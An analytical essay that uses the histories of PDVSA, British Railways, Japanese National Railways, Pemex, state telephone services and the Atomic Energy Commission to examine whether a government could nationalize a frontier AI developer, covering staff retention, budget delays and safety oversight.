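President Carlos Andrés Pérez nationalized Venezuela's whole oil industry on 1 January 1976. According to Caracas Chronicles' *The Theft That Never Was* (2025), the transfer went smoothly, and the government compensated the large foreign companies and invited them to work with the new state company, Petróleos de Venezuela (PDVSA). Before the takeover, the government had signed renewable two-year contracts to sell the oil. PDVSA was a holding company that left the old companies' administration and operations largely as they were, so most employees kept the same managers and procedures.

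The foreign owners had also replaced most of their expatriates by then. At Creole, Exxon's Venezuelan subsidiary, their number fell from 2,200 in the 1950s to 200 at nationalization, according to a company history on aukevisser.nl, an enthusiast's site. The staff also had a voice in the terms. In 1974 Gustavo Coronel and two colleagues, who thought politicians knew too little about running an oil industry, hired a room for 30 people to discuss the plans. In his account for the American Association of Petroleum Geologists, about 500 people came and founded an association that night to take part in the debate.

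By the 1980s and 1990s, PDVSA's managers had made it a model of an efficient state-owned enterprise and a reliable partner for foreign companies, according to *Venezuela's PDVSA and World Energy Markets* (Mares and Altamirano, 2007). But many Venezuelans doubted that the company benefited them, and the paper reports the complaint that it grew richer while the country grew poorer.

### The strike and the dismissals

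After becoming president in 1999, Hugo Chávez set out to bring PDVSA under his control. *Leader says former PDVSA workers still hope to win battle* (Fletcher, 2003) reports the version of events that Luis Vielma, PDVSA's former head of production, gave at an industry conference. Nearly 300 professionals took early retirement when Chávez named his first board, and two more boards followed within three years. In February 2002 Chávez replaced PDVSA's president and directors. Managers who considered the new directors inexperienced political appointees went on strike in April, and Chávez fired seven of them on live television. A failed coup that month removed him for two days.

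PDVSA's staff struck again in December 2002, as part of a general strike to force President Hugo Chávez out. Oil output fell to 25,000 barrels a day. Human Rights Watch's *Organized Labor* describes how the government banned the strike on 8 December, won a court order 11 days later and then dismissed more than 18,000 people who had not returned. The Los Angeles Times' *Venezuela's Oil Workers Moving On* put the number at 20,000, about half the workforce.

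The government called the strike an "oil coup" and argued that a stoppage meant to overthrow an elected president was not a labor dispute, so the usual protections did not apply. PDVSA's president, Alí Rodríguez Araque, said the company had lost people through "a mass abandonment of their posts", according to Fletcher's *Venezuelan officials say they have program to improve PDVSA* (2003). The oil minister claimed that strikers had done more damage than an occupying army would have, according to BNamericas' *Minister*.

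Managers who had stayed at work supported parts of this account in Oil & Gas Journal's *PDVSA's credibility push bumps up against lingering concerns over more political unrest* (2003). They alleged that departing managers had taken whole databases. They also said the company had been overstaffed for years, citing an earlier internal study that had reportedly found 12,000 surplus employees. With fewer people, they said, the main refining complex had cut its operating cost from $1.90 to $1.47 a barrel.

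The dismissed workers said they had defended a company that hired on merit. Vielma said he never left his post and was keeping part of the company running under a contingency plan when Rodríguez fired him on 26 December for refusing to act against the strikers. Many others learned of their dismissal from lists in the newspapers. Two former employees gave similar accounts in GEO ExPro's *Before the collapse in oil production, Venezuela saw another collapse*, under changed names to protect relatives. One, who worked at Intevep, PDVSA's research center, remembered politicians visiting the laboratories to find out who supported Chávez. She said about 1,600 Intevep staff appeared on a single dismissal list.

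Both sides were partly right. The strikers wanted Chávez gone, and the stoppage caused damage. But Fletcher notes that PDVSA's president had earlier justified at least 7,000 of the first 12,300 dismissals as cost-cutting, which undermined the claim that the workers had abandoned their jobs. The International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labor rights, found the strike legitimate because the strikers had also made demands about economic policy and the running of PDVSA. It held that the government could punish individuals for proven sabotage but could not dismiss people for taking part.

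#### How many of the experts left

The estimates differ widely, as the table shows.

| Source | Group counted | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times | Engineers | 75% |
| | Research scientists | 70% |
| | Refinery employees | 50% |
| Mares and Altamirano | Executives and middle managers | 67% |
| | Professionals | 56% |
| Fletcher, quoting Vielma | Executives | 70% |
| | Professional and technical staff | 55% |
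| | Other workers | 22% |
| Oil & Gas Journal, western division only | Executives | 97% |
| | Technical professionals | 73% |
| | Unionized workers | 36% |

Most of the disagreement comes from counting different things. "Engineers" is a narrower group than "professionals", which can include accountants and lawyers. The western division suffered more than the company as a whole. Some counts also predate the end of the firings. The Christian Science Monitor's *Venezuela's oil strike may be over, but industry faces high hurdles* reported up to 12,000 dismissals in February 2003, while the firings were still going on. Sources also disagree about the size of the workforce before the strike. If 18,000 people left a workforce of 33,000, as Fletcher reports, the company lost 55 percent of its staff. If the workforce was 39,000, as Inter Press Service reports, it lost 46 percent.

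Every breakdown by rank shows the heaviest losses at the top. A company that was merely overstaffed would want to lose people in a different order.

The offices that kept track of the business also lost most of their staff. Mares and Altamirano put the losses at 87 percent in finance and 80 percent in planning. Venezuela later missed a $35 million payment on debt tied to the price of oil. The government said it had the money, but it could not work out how much it owed without the people it had dismissed.

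### How quickly output recovered

PDVSA restarted its wells with the remaining staff, soldiers, retirees and consultants. By February 2003 the government claimed output of 1.9 million barrels a day, and recovery was faster than many analysts had expected, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Rodríguez said output was back to normal by the end of March, at about 3.1 million. Even in late 2003, the opposition put output at 2.6 million, close to OPEC's figure.

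Much of that gap comes from different definitions of output. PDVSA counted extra-heavy crude and natural gas liquids, which OPEC left out, and estimated these and similar products at 360,000 barrels a day. That leaves about 140,000 barrels a day unexplained. PDVSA officials also admitted to Oil & Gas Journal that they had sometimes overstated output early in the recovery.

The dispute continued in 2005, when the government claimed output of 3.2 million barrels a day and industry experts told the Los Angeles Times that the true figure was nearer 2.6 million. The experts put output before the strike at 3.5 million, which implies a fall of about a quarter. Inter Press Service put normal output at 2.5 to 3.0 million, and from the top of that range the fall is only about an eighth.

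National output also overstates what PDVSA's own staff could produce, because private companies pumped about 1 million barrels a day of it. Mares and Altamirano calculate that if the outside estimate of 2.6 million was right, PDVSA itself may have produced as little as 1.6 million.

PDVSA restored pumping faster than research. It sent several hundred specialists from Intevep, its research arm, to fill gaps in operations and put most research programs on hold. The Los Angeles Times found in 2005 that almost the whole heavy-oil research staff had left. A dozen of them had joined the engineering school at the University of Calgary in Alberta, which has similar oil. Heavy and extra-heavy crude made up most of the reserves that Venezuela hoped to develop, so PDVSA had lost the people it would need for its next fields.

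According to Human Rights Watch, the Venezuelan government ordered private oil companies in the country not to hire the people it had dismissed. This made their loss harder to reverse. An estimated 1,000 went abroad, to Canada, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and other oil-producing countries.

### Why output later collapsed

The effect of losing staff is clearest from 2003 to 2005, when oil prices were rising, foreign partners were still in the country, and the United States had not yet imposed oil sanctions. But the shutdown also did physical damage, so some of the fall in output came from the strike itself. Refinery operators told Oil & Gas Journal that strikers had expected to be back within weeks and had not prepared the units for a long stop.

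Over the following decade the government took money out of the company. PDVSA put $2.3 billion into one development fund in 2005 and budgeted almost $1 billion for social programs that year, according to Mares and Altamirano. It sold oil at home for about $8 a barrel that cost it $14 or $15, and it shipped discounted oil to Cuba. This was a mixed form of political capture, because the money did reach poor Venezuelans, though Mares and Altamirano think it probably also fed corruption and favoritism. Pressure on staff continued. *The Global State of Workers' Rights* records that during the 2006 election campaign PDVSA's chief suggested that employees who did not want to vote for Chávez should leave.

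Then the government drove out much of the foreign expertise it now depended on. In 2007 it required foreign companies to renegotiate their contracts and give it majority control. Most accepted but invested far less afterward, while ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips refused and left. Both had special skill in extra-heavy oil, and JPT, an oil engineering magazine, dates Venezuela's decline from then. PDVSA had already lost its own heavy-oil researchers, and each loss made the other worse.

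Hernández and Monaldi (2016), in *Weathering Collapse*, found that output from fields PDVSA operated alone fell much faster than output from its joint ventures with foreign companies. Both groups of fields faced the same oil price and government. The comparison is imperfect because the older fields were declining anyway, but it suggests that PDVSA's own weaknesses mattered. Hernández and Monaldi attribute the poor results to a combination of causes, including the 2003 firings, the cash the government took, changes to contracts and taxes, and power cuts.

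Output fell most steeply after oil prices dropped in 2014. Phenomenal World's *Energy Offshoots* (2024) reports that it was still 3 million barrels a day in 2013. That figure is probably closer to the government's way of counting, but even a lower one would mean that the dismissals alone cannot explain the collapse. For a decade, high prices and foreign partners had hidden PDVSA's weakness. When prices fell, the company could no longer pay for maintenance and new wells.

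American sanctions made things worse, but the oil sanctions came late. The Baker Institute's *The Collapse and Upcoming Rise of Venezuela and Its Oil Industry* puts output at barely 1.2 million barrels a day by the end of 2018, before the United States imposed oil sanctions, so those sanctions cannot account for the fall up to then. Financial sanctions explain some of it. They had already cut PDVSA off from credit, and the economist Francisco Rodríguez (2022) argues that they did significant harm to the joint ventures. Output dropped below 1 million barrels a day in March 2019 and reached its low in September 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service.

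Venezuela's oil production was back at about 1 million barrels a day in October 2025, according to US government figures in YCharts' *Venezuela Crude Oil Production*. A US naval blockade in December forced PDVSA to cut production deeply, and in January 2026 American forces captured Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro. Under the interim president, Delcy Rodríguez, the government has courted foreign investors. It reported 1,224,000 barrels a day for October 2026, according to EFE's *La producción petrolera nacional mantiene el crecimiento* (2026). Rodríguez announced 1.269 million in November, according to De La Cruz's state radio report, *Venezuela reaches oil production of 1.269 million barrels per day* (2026).

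The International Energy Agency warned in November that Venezuela's oil output had stalled after growing strongly from January to August, and that it would not rise quickly without more investment and maintenance, especially in ports and electricity supply (EFE, *Venezuela prevé producir tres millones de barriles diarios de petróleo*, 2026). ExxonMobil has agreed to return to Venezuela after 19 years. PDVSA expects to need ten years to reach 3 million barrels a day, a level it last sustained around the turn of the century.

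### What separated the cases

The speed of a takeover does not by itself determine whether experts stay. Venezuela's oil industry changed owners on a single day in 1976 and kept its staff. There and in Saudi Arabia, employees kept their colleagues and working methods, the former owners kept a paid role, and local people had spent years training for the senior jobs. Iran, by contrast, offered its British staff their old terms but had no arrangement with their former employer, and Iranians held few of the top technical posts.

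Buying a company in stages probably still helps, because it gives employees time to see whether the new owner keeps its promises. The Saudi government took seven years to buy Aramco, so the company's engineers could see how it behaved as a part owner before it took full ownership.

Venezuela's purge came 27 years after the state took ownership of PDVSA, so it is harder to use as evidence about nationalization. Even if one government takes over an enterprise carefully, a later one can dismiss its experts. Public ownership made this possible in Venezuela because the president appointed the company's board. A well-designed purchase of an AI developer would therefore protect its staff only in part, and they would also want to know what the next administration could do to them.

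### The argument that an AI developer cannot be seized

The engineer jhallard argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that coercion would destroy what the government wanted to control. jhallard spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier developer and wrote the piece after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026. In it, jhallard assumes the government has every legal power it might need and asks what it would lose by using that power.

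Frontier AI companies resemble heavy industry in their demand for buildings, chips and electricity, but nobody has a reliable recipe for a better model. Success depends on the judgment of a few researchers who decide which experiments to trust and which large training runs to risk. A researcher at the 99th percentile might therefore earn 50 times as much as one at the 75th. Researchers can move to a rival whenever they like, because California does not enforce noncompete agreements. Many already have tens of millions of dollars, so they care less about money than about the work and the mission.

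The essay then describes a hypothetical dispute in stages. The government first forces Anthropic to hand over an existing model, which is no longer the best available within three months. It then demands the newest model, which refuses some military tasks because of how Anthropic trained it. The government compels the company to train the refusals out. Employees stop working late and start writing defensive memos, so the retraining takes twice as long as usual. Three or four senior people leave within a month, probably starting with alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended. Their teams have to reorganize, and investors grow nervous. The government props the company up with loan guarantees in return for board seats, and security clearances divide the staff. By the end, the government controls a company that has fallen behind its rivals.

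Anthropic completed its record share sale in November, after the Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act against it and politicians had spent months discussing public stakes. This is evidence against the engineer's expectation that the mere prospect of nationalization would frighten investors away from the whole industry, though an actual seizure might still cut off Anthropic's funding.

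The evidence on staff is thinner. The essay doesn't count resignations after the February dispute or survey employees' views on government work, relying instead on the industry's history. Senior OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic over disagreements about safety, when staying would have looked like the better financial choice. Meta hired leading researchers with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars and still had not regained a place among the top American developers. The Meta example also weakens the threat of resignation a little. If a strong team is worth more than the sum of its members, researchers who leave one by one will not easily rebuild what they had, though a group that leaves together might.

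The argument also applies to coercion rather than to public control in general. For simplicity, the engineer assumes that no frontier company is willing to give the government what it wants. The British staff in Iran behaved much as this account predicts, but Aramco's American staff and the Venezuelan staff in 1976 did not. A purchase that the company's leaders and staff had agreed to would differ from the event in the essay.

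Venezuela's experience supports the claim that researchers are harder to replace than operators. PDVSA, the state oil company, used retirees and soldiers to get most of its oil flowing again within months, but it did not get its researchers back. Running an existing model for customers is roughly like pumping from an existing field, and a government could probably keep that going with fewer staff. Training the next model is closer to PDVSA's heavy-oil research, but an AI developer could not neglect training for nearly as long as PDVSA neglected that research.

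### Does automation make the staff less important?

The engineer raises the main objection to this argument in the same essay. Developers are trying to automate their own research, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of the research. On this view, a company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers would break under pressure, but one run by 15 executives who oversee automated research would look more like a defense contractor, which governments know how to manage. The essay suggests that a patient government might wait until the staff had lost their power to resist.

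Automation could also help a new owner because AI agents record what they tried and what happened. Knowledge that only researchers once held is now partly written down. A government that took over a developer would get those records and the models that did the work, which would make the handover less like Abadan, where the know-how left with the staff.

But the people who remain may matter more. If 50 researchers direct the work that 1,000 used to do, each departure does more harm, and a rival can get most of what the company knows by recruiting fewer people. The engineer thinks the last 50 might keep great leverage indefinitely. Nobody knows yet which effect is stronger, and it probably differs by task. Programming depends less on particular people than it did two years ago, but deciding what to attempt or judging whether a model is safe to release may still depend on them a great deal.

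Automation also makes a slow year more damaging, because better coding models help their makers build the next model sooner. A developer that loses time to a reorganization falls behind rivals whose tools keep improving.

Given this uncertainty, a government would be unwise to count on needing fewer people. Schneier and Sanders's plan for civil-service pay would remove one of the things that kept staff in place in the smoother oil takeovers. Paying full market value for the shares would give many senior employees enough money to quit. The government could reduce that risk by paying them part of the money over several years, on condition that they stay.

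Barring people from joining rivals may not keep them in the country, even if it costs less than other options. Venezuela did something similar when it barred private companies from hiring the strikers, and some of its best specialists went abroad. The United States would have a similar difficulty with its foreign researchers. The engineer notes that a meaningful share of staff at frontier developers work on visas or hold a second citizenship. Strict clearance rules could exclude them from the work even if they wanted to stay.

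Timing may be the biggest obstacle. Aramco's handover worked partly because nobody was in a hurry. A government is most likely to seize an AI developer in a crisis, when it has no time to negotiate with the staff or train replacements. Officials who think they may one day need that power could settle the terms for employees now. Venezuela's oil workers began arguing over their terms more than a year before the state took over.

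## Paying for continued investment

Researchers who stay after a takeover still need computers. A private AI developer pays for them with money from customers, lenders and shareholders, and it can go back to investors whenever it runs short. A state owner can hold down the company's prices, cap its borrowing, take its profits in tax and set its grants one year at a time, which can leave it with too little investment. But a government can also keep funding an enterprise that spends badly, because closing it would lose votes. British Railways was first short of investment and later kept its funding despite spending badly.

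### Why governments keep paying

The Hungarian economist János Kornai coined the term "soft budget constraint" for the expectation that the state will cover an enterprise's losses, which weakens the pressure to control costs. He was describing socialist economies, where loss-making state enterprises never had to close. According to Gérard Roland, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021), these enterprises barely responded to prices and kept demanding more supplies, which led to shortages across the economy.

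*Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) extends the idea to market economies and compares it with other commitment problems, in which people make threats they will later have good reason to drop. Suppose a state railway asks for £100 million to build a line that will bring benefits worth £120 million, spends the money, and then reports that it needs another £50 million. Half a line is worth nothing, so the government does better to pay the £50 million and get the £120 million of benefits. The line has then cost £150 million, a price the government would not have approved at the start. Managers who foresee this have little reason to give an honest first estimate, and they know that any threat to stop the project is empty.

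### British Railways

In the years just after the 1948 nationalization, the railways had too little money and material to replace what the war had worn out. Steel was scarce, and in 1952 the government gave them only about 80 percent of the amount they had planned to use.

In 1955 the British Transport Commission, the public body that ran Britain's railways, published its Modernisation Plan. The plan was to spend £1,200 million over 15 years on diesel and electric trains, better track and signals, and faster freight. Jones's *Direct line to Beeching and beyond?* reports that managers expected the plan to bring in an extra £85 million a year, a return of about 7 percent. The government endorsed the plan, and in 1956 it accepted a forecast that the railways would break even by 1961 or 1962.

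The estimated cost soon rose to £1,500 million, a figure the transport minister gave Parliament, according to Hansard, its official record. The Treasury later put it at £1,660 million. The railways' operating deficit rose from £16 million in 1956 to £48 million in 1958, and had passed £100 million by 1962.

Much of the money went on things the railways did not need. They bought at least 40,000 new wagons a year without making better use of them. In 1961 they finished a huge coaling plant for steam engines at a depot that closed in 1965. The Commission's finance department told outside advisers that it could not work out the return on any single part of the plan.

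The largest project, electrifying the main line from London to Manchester, closely fits Kornai's problem. In 1960 a committee of MPs criticized the Commission for starting it without a proper estimate of costs and returns, but recommended finishing it. A group of businessmen advising the government wanted to pause the whole plan. They asked the Commission's chairman, Sir Brian Robertson, what it would cost to break the contracts, and he did not give a figure.

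Ministers had helped cause the losses. When the Commission asked to raise its charges in 1956, the government allowed smaller increases and accepted a bigger deficit for another six months. It then lent the Commission money to cover its losses and let it borrow to pay interest. Nineteenth-century laws also obliged the railways to carry almost any goods customers brought them, until Parliament abolished the duty in 1962. Truck operators had no such duty, and general freight by rail dropped from 55 million tons in 1948 to 36 million in 1958.

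State ownership alone cannot explain the waste. France's railway was also state-owned, but in 1957 it moved about four times as much freight per wagon as Britain's, and it planned its new locomotives far more carefully.

The plan's failure led to closures. Between 1961 and 1969, the network shrank from about 18,200 route-miles to 12,100, and more than half the stations closed. By 1968 the government was writing off much of the railways' capital debt. One MP asked whether the minister was using "accountancy gymnastics" to hide the deficit (Hansard, 1968).

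#### From loose money to tight limits

Governments responded to these losses with a series of financial controls. In Hansard (1980), the transport minister listed a ceiling on total investment from the early 1960s, a legal limit on borrowing from 1962, a limit on passenger grants from 1974, and an annual limit on external finance from 1976. The annual limit covered all money a state industry could get from outside its own business, including loans, so the railways could not avoid it by borrowing.

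Leon Brittan, a Treasury minister, explained in Hansard that ordinary market discipline does not apply when a state industry raises money, so the government has to decide how much it can raise. This follows from the soft budget constraint, because lenders who know the state will repay them have no reason to ask whether the project is good.

But the Treasury also had to fit the railways into its own borrowing targets, which changed with the economy. The government set the external finance limit one year at a time, and it varied too much for managers to plan a ten-year program, even though new trains last for decades. In 1990–91 prices, the limit fell from £1,545 million in 1979–80 to £700 million in 1990–91, according to Hansard (1991). British Rail, as the railways were now called, overshot the 1990–91 limit by £316 million. Hansard (1992) gives the limit for 1992–93 as £2,096 million, three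 times the figure of two years earlier.

The Treasury did try to look further ahead. According to a government paper from about 1979 in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation archive, ministers normally approved all of a state industry's planned investment for the next year, 85 percent for the year after and 70 percent for the third year.

Tight limits did control costs. In the 1980s the cost of each unit of passenger service fell by about 1.8 percent a year, and by 1993 British Rail was the least-subsidized railway in Europe, according to *Railways as Patient Capital* (Lewis and Offer, 2021). Lewis and Offer favor public ownership, but Jones also describes the network as "investment-starved but effective at controlling costs". A railway can run on little investment for a decade or more because its track and trains wear out slowly.

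### Japanese National Railways

Japanese National Railways (JNR) kept investing but often had to build and run the wrong lines. It lost money every year from 1964 until the government broke it up in 1987. The Nippon Foundation, a Japanese charity, says JNR had little fear of bankruptcy and little control over its own affairs. The law set its fares, its wages followed those of civil servants, and it could seldom close a loss-making line. In fiscal 1985 it took in ¥3.6 trillion and spent ¥5.6 trillion.

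Japanese members of parliament wanted railways in their constituencies. The Los Angeles Times' *Bills Constitute Largest Reform Since End of Occupation* called rail building a traditional "pork barrel" and reported that remote lines Parliament forced on Japanese National Railways had produced operating deficits of up to $9.3 billion a year.

In 1968 JNR's planners identified 83 short, little-used lines, about 2,590 kilometers, that cheaper buses could replace. Local residents protested, and by 1972 JNR had closed only 116 kilometers. Meanwhile, a separate public corporation was building new rural lines for JNR to run, most of them also at a loss. The closures stopped when Kakuei Tanaka, who promoted regional construction, became prime minister in 1972.

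The government at first gave JNR no subsidies because it expected the railway to cover its own costs. Takahashi's *Japanese National Railways' financing schemes and bankruptcy* (2019) traces the collapse directly to how JNR borrowed instead. From 1965 it sold large amounts of high-interest bonds that the government did not guarantee. By the 1967 fiscal year, its interest and other debt costs were ¥101.2 billion, about the same as the ¥104 billion it raised from these bonds, so it was borrowing to pay interest on earlier debt.

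Unlike a private company in that position, JNR kept borrowing for two more decades. *With the Goal of Completing the Japan National RailWay Reform*, by Japan's transport ministry, puts JNR's long-term debt at ¥25.1 trillion by early 1987. The more common figure is ¥37.1 trillion, which includes other liabilities. About ¥5 trillion of that total was for pensions and similar obligations, according to JR East, one of the companies that replaced JNR.

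According to MLIT's *The Scale of Long-term Debts at the Start of the JNR Reform*, the new companies took on ¥11.6 trillion of JNR's debt, as much as they could repay from their own income, and a special corporation took the other ¥25.5 trillion and sold JNR's land to reduce it. What remained in 1998 became part of the national debt. Some of the debt had paid for useful investment in the first bullet trains and in more commuter services around Tokyo, which were badly overcrowded.

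### Pemex

Mexico's government has treated Pemex, the state oil company it set up after the 1938 expropriation, as a source of tax revenue. For much of the 2000s, oil supplied about a third of the federal government's income. The main tax worked like a charge on output, because Pemex could deduct only a few dollars of costs per barrel. Pemex could therefore owe more than it had earned, as in 2008, when it made about 660 billion pesos before taxes and duties and owed about 770 billion.

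Pemex had to borrow to drill new wells. From the late 1990s, private lenders financed large projects under a scheme that kept most of the debt out of the government's accounts until 2009. The loans gave Pemex money that its annual budgets did not, but taxes left it too little to repay them. Its financial debt rose to more than $110 billion by 2020, the largest of any oil company.

Crude oil production peaked at about 3.4 million barrels a day in 2004 and had fallen to about 1.4 million by 2025. Much of the fall was geological. Cantarell, a giant offshore field, supplied more than 2 million barrels a day at its peak and then declined rapidly, as it would have under any owner. But a company with more of its own cash could have spent more on finding replacements. When the government did pay for a large project after 2018, it chose a refinery in the president's home state, which cost at least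 twice its original budget of $8 billion.

The government has since cut Pemex's main tax rate from 65 percent of the taxable value of output in 2019 to 30 percent in 2024, and in 2025 it raised $12 billion for the company through a special issue of notes. By the end of that year Pemex's financial debt was about $85 billion, and the 2026 federal budget provided a further 263 billion pesos, roughly $14 billion, to help with repayments. Heavy taxation helped make Pemex dependent on this support, and its situation is now closer to a soft budget constraint than to overtaxation.

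It is harder to say whether all this has affected Pemex's safety record. An explosion at a gas plant near Reynosa killed about 30 people in 2012. In 2021 a fire on an offshore platform killed at least five and briefly cut off about a quarter of Mexico's oil output. Two more workers died in a platform fire in 2023. Aging equipment and postponed maintenance are plausible causes of some of these accidents.

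A link between Pemex's finances and its accidents is plausible but unproven. The rate of injuries serious enough to keep its staff off work fell by more than half between 2005 and 2010, while its finances were under severe strain. That rate mostly counts falls and similar accidents, so it is a poor guide to the risk of explosions, which are too rare to show a clear trend. Some deaths also had little to do with maintenance. In 2019, at least 130 people died when fuel from a pipeline that thieves had opened caught fire. Private companies also cut maintenance to save money, as BP did before the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery.

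### Telephones in Britain and France

Britain's Post Office took over the National Telephone Company, which ran most of the country's telephones, at the start of 1912. Everyone had known the date for years, so the company had little reason to build lines it would soon have to sell. Lewis and Offer found the same effect in British trams. An 1870 law let towns buy private tramways after 21 years with only limited compensation, and owners let their lines run down as the date approached. The threat of a takeover can reduce investment before the government owns anything, especially if investors expect a low price.

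Under the Post Office, telephones competed with schools, houses and defense for money that Parliament and the Treasury controlled. After the Second World War the waiting list for a telephone reached about half a million, and from 1948 many new residential customers had to share a line with a neighbor. These customers were willing to pay, and the service could have borrowed against their bills, but the Treasury limited the service's investment as part of managing the whole economy.

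The problem continued after British Telecom split from the Post Office in 1981, because it was still a state corporation and its borrowing counted as government borrowing. Officials spent months trying to design a bond that would avoid this, but failed. The government sold half of the company in 1984, partly to let it raise money elsewhere.

France started from a worse position than Britain. In 1970 it had just over 4 million telephone lines, less than half as many, and new customers often waited more than a year. It had about 7 million lines in 1975 and about 20 million by the end of 1982. By the mid-1980s it had overtaken Britain. The state owned and ran the French telephone service throughout.

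The money came largely from outside the annual budget. A public fund set up in 1967 issued bonds for the telephone service, and from 1970 the government authorized special companies, starting with Finextel, to raise money from private investors. These companies bought exchanges and other equipment and leased them to the telephone service, which became the owner at the end of the lease. Investors received tax advantages, and the telephone service paid the rent out of customers' bills.

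The money would have achieved less without several other factors. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing made telephones a national priority, and the service's new head, Gérard Théry, had a target measured in telephone lines rather than francs. The service could raise its charges, and it made its suppliers compete harder for orders. French engineers had already developed digital exchanges. Above all, millions of people were waiting for a telephone, so almost every new line brought in income at once.

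The arrangement depended on political restraint, which ended in the early 1980s when a new government began taking money from the telephone service to support its general budget and the French electronics industry. By then most of the network was in place.

### What AI developers spend

The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, mostly on research and training rather than on answering customers' questions. In early 2026 OpenAI reportedly told investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, an average of $120 billion a year over five years.

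Even a smaller developer's budget is comparable to that of a federal science agency. Elon Musk's xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Its operating costs were therefore about $9.6 billion. The National Science Foundation, which funds research in most fields of science at US universities, has a budget of about $9 billion.

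AI developers pay for continued investment in several ways. They sell shares, as Anthropic did in November. They earn money from customers, and Anthropic's annualized revenue was approaching $47 billion in May. They also spread the cost through long contracts with cloud companies, which pay for the chips and buildings up front with their own cash and loans. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) cites a McKinsey estimate that worldwide spending on AI data centers will reach $5.2 trillion by 2030, with about 40 percent of it in the United States.

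Some AI companies still lose large sums. Lichtenberg cites internal OpenAI documents that projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026. A government that bought OpenAI would have to cover such losses every year, on top of the purchase price.

### How a late budget falls short

American federal agencies start preparing a budget about 18 months before the year in which they will spend it. This matters little for an agency whose costs rise slowly. But suppose an AI developer's need for money doubles every year, and Congress gives it a budget that matches its need on the day officials fix the amount. When the money arrives 18 months later, it covers

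2^(−1.5) ≈ 0.35

or about 35 percent of the need. The general formula is g^(−t), where g is the number by which the need multiplies each year and t is the delay in years.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. At that rate, a budget that matches the cost of training such a model when it is set would cover about 27 percent of the cost 18 months later.

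| Yearly growth in need | Share covered after 18 months | Share covered after 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent, typical of a mature industry | 93% | 98% |
| 16 percent, the growth in French telephone lines from 1975 to 1982 | 80% | 93% |
| Doubling | 35% | 71% |
| 2.4 times, the growth in AI training costs | 27% | 65% |

The figures are an illustration, not a forecast. Training costs are only part of a developer's spending, and growth of 2.4 times a year cannot continue indefinitely. Officials could also budget for expected rather than current need. Even the Treasury's old rule of approving 70 percent of planned investment for the third year would do better than 27 percent, if the plan had forecast growth correctly. But a legislature would have to more than double the budget each year based on a forecast, and the Modernisation Plan shows that such forecasts can be wrong.

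A government can do more about the delay than about the growth. Shortening the delay to six months would raise the share covered from 27 to 65 percent. Congress could give a public developer a standing right to borrow, as it did for the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity company that repays its debts from customers' bills. The Authority can invest without waiting for an annual vote, but its $30 billion borrowing limit was set in 1979. An AI developer would outgrow a fixed limit like that within a year or two.

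A public AI developer could also raise money through leasing companies, as France did for its telephone exchanges, and AI developers' cloud contracts already work in a similar way. A French telephone exchange brought in rent for many years, but AI models go out of date quickly. Lenders would therefore want assurance that the developer's next model would also find customers, or that the government would pay the rent if it did not.

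### Would the state's money be cheaper?

Supporters of public ownership point out that a government can borrow more cheaply than any company, especially one that loses billions of dollars a year. If a developer needs $100 billion, investors want a return of 15 percent, and the government can borrow at 5 percent, public finance would save $10 billion a year. Schneier and Sanders expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have trouble raising money at all, which would make the advantage greater still.

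Lewis and Offer generalize the argument. An investor who lends at 10 percent gets the original sum back in interest after ten years, so a private project has to pay for itself sooner than that. At 2 percent the limit is 50 years. Railways take longer to pay off than commercial lenders will wait, so governments usually own them or guarantee their income. Governments can wait longer, spread the risk over all taxpayers, and accept no financial return if the project is useful enough.

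However, Lewis and Offer also think competitive markets work best for short-lived products. By that test, frontier models are poor candidates for state finance, while the buildings and power supplies that serve them are better ones. The computing utility that Schneier and Sanders propose is more like the railways and the French telephone service, though its chips would need replacing every few years.

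Cheap money is also of limited use if it arrives late. If the $100 billion developer got only 27 percent of what it needed, an interest rate ten percentage points lower would save it $2.7 billion a year, but it would still be $73 billion short. The government's advantage would be worth much more if it came with a standing right to borrow.

The risk remains when the state borrows. Lenders accept a low rate because taxpayers will repay them even if the project fails, so they also do not check how the enterprise spends the money.

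A government can also lend its credit to a company it does not own. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal guarantee for the financing of AI computing, then played the idea down after public criticism. Brookings compares such support with the land grants and 30-year loans that the United States gave private railroad companies from 1862. The public carried much of the risk while the owners kept the profits, and farmers in towns with only one railroad paid whatever it charged. Congress did not set up a regulator until 1887. Brookings concludes that public money for AI should come with a duty to give everyone fair access to the computing it pays for. This duty would address unfair prices but not the soft budget constraint, because a developer with a federal guarantee could expect a rescue whoever owned its shares.

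## Separating safety oversight from the operator

A government that has spent heavily on an enterprise wants it to produce. If the government also decides whether the enterprise is safe to run, it has a conflict of interest, because every safety stop means losing money, cutting output or breaking a public promise.

Suppose a state-owned reactor has a fault that creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident costing $10 billion. The expected loss is $10 million a year, so a one-time $5 million repair is worth making. But an official who expects to hold the post for four years has a reason to put it off, because the $5 million comes out of this year's budget and the chance of an accident in those four years is only 0.4 percent.

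Managers of private plants face the same temptation, but a regulator with no stake in their output can fine them or shut them down. Public ownership can remove that outside check.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over the wartime bomb program. After a 1954 law let private companies build power reactors, the Commission had to make material for weapons, encourage nuclear power and protect the public from the dangers of both. It moved its licensing staff into a separate branch in 1961, but the same five commissioners still oversaw all three jobs.

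In 1957 the Commission published an estimate that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill about 3,400 people. Its staff updated the study in 1964 and 1965 for the much bigger reactors that companies were then planning. The new estimates were much higher, and the Commission decided not to publish them. It released them in 1973, after critics threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act.

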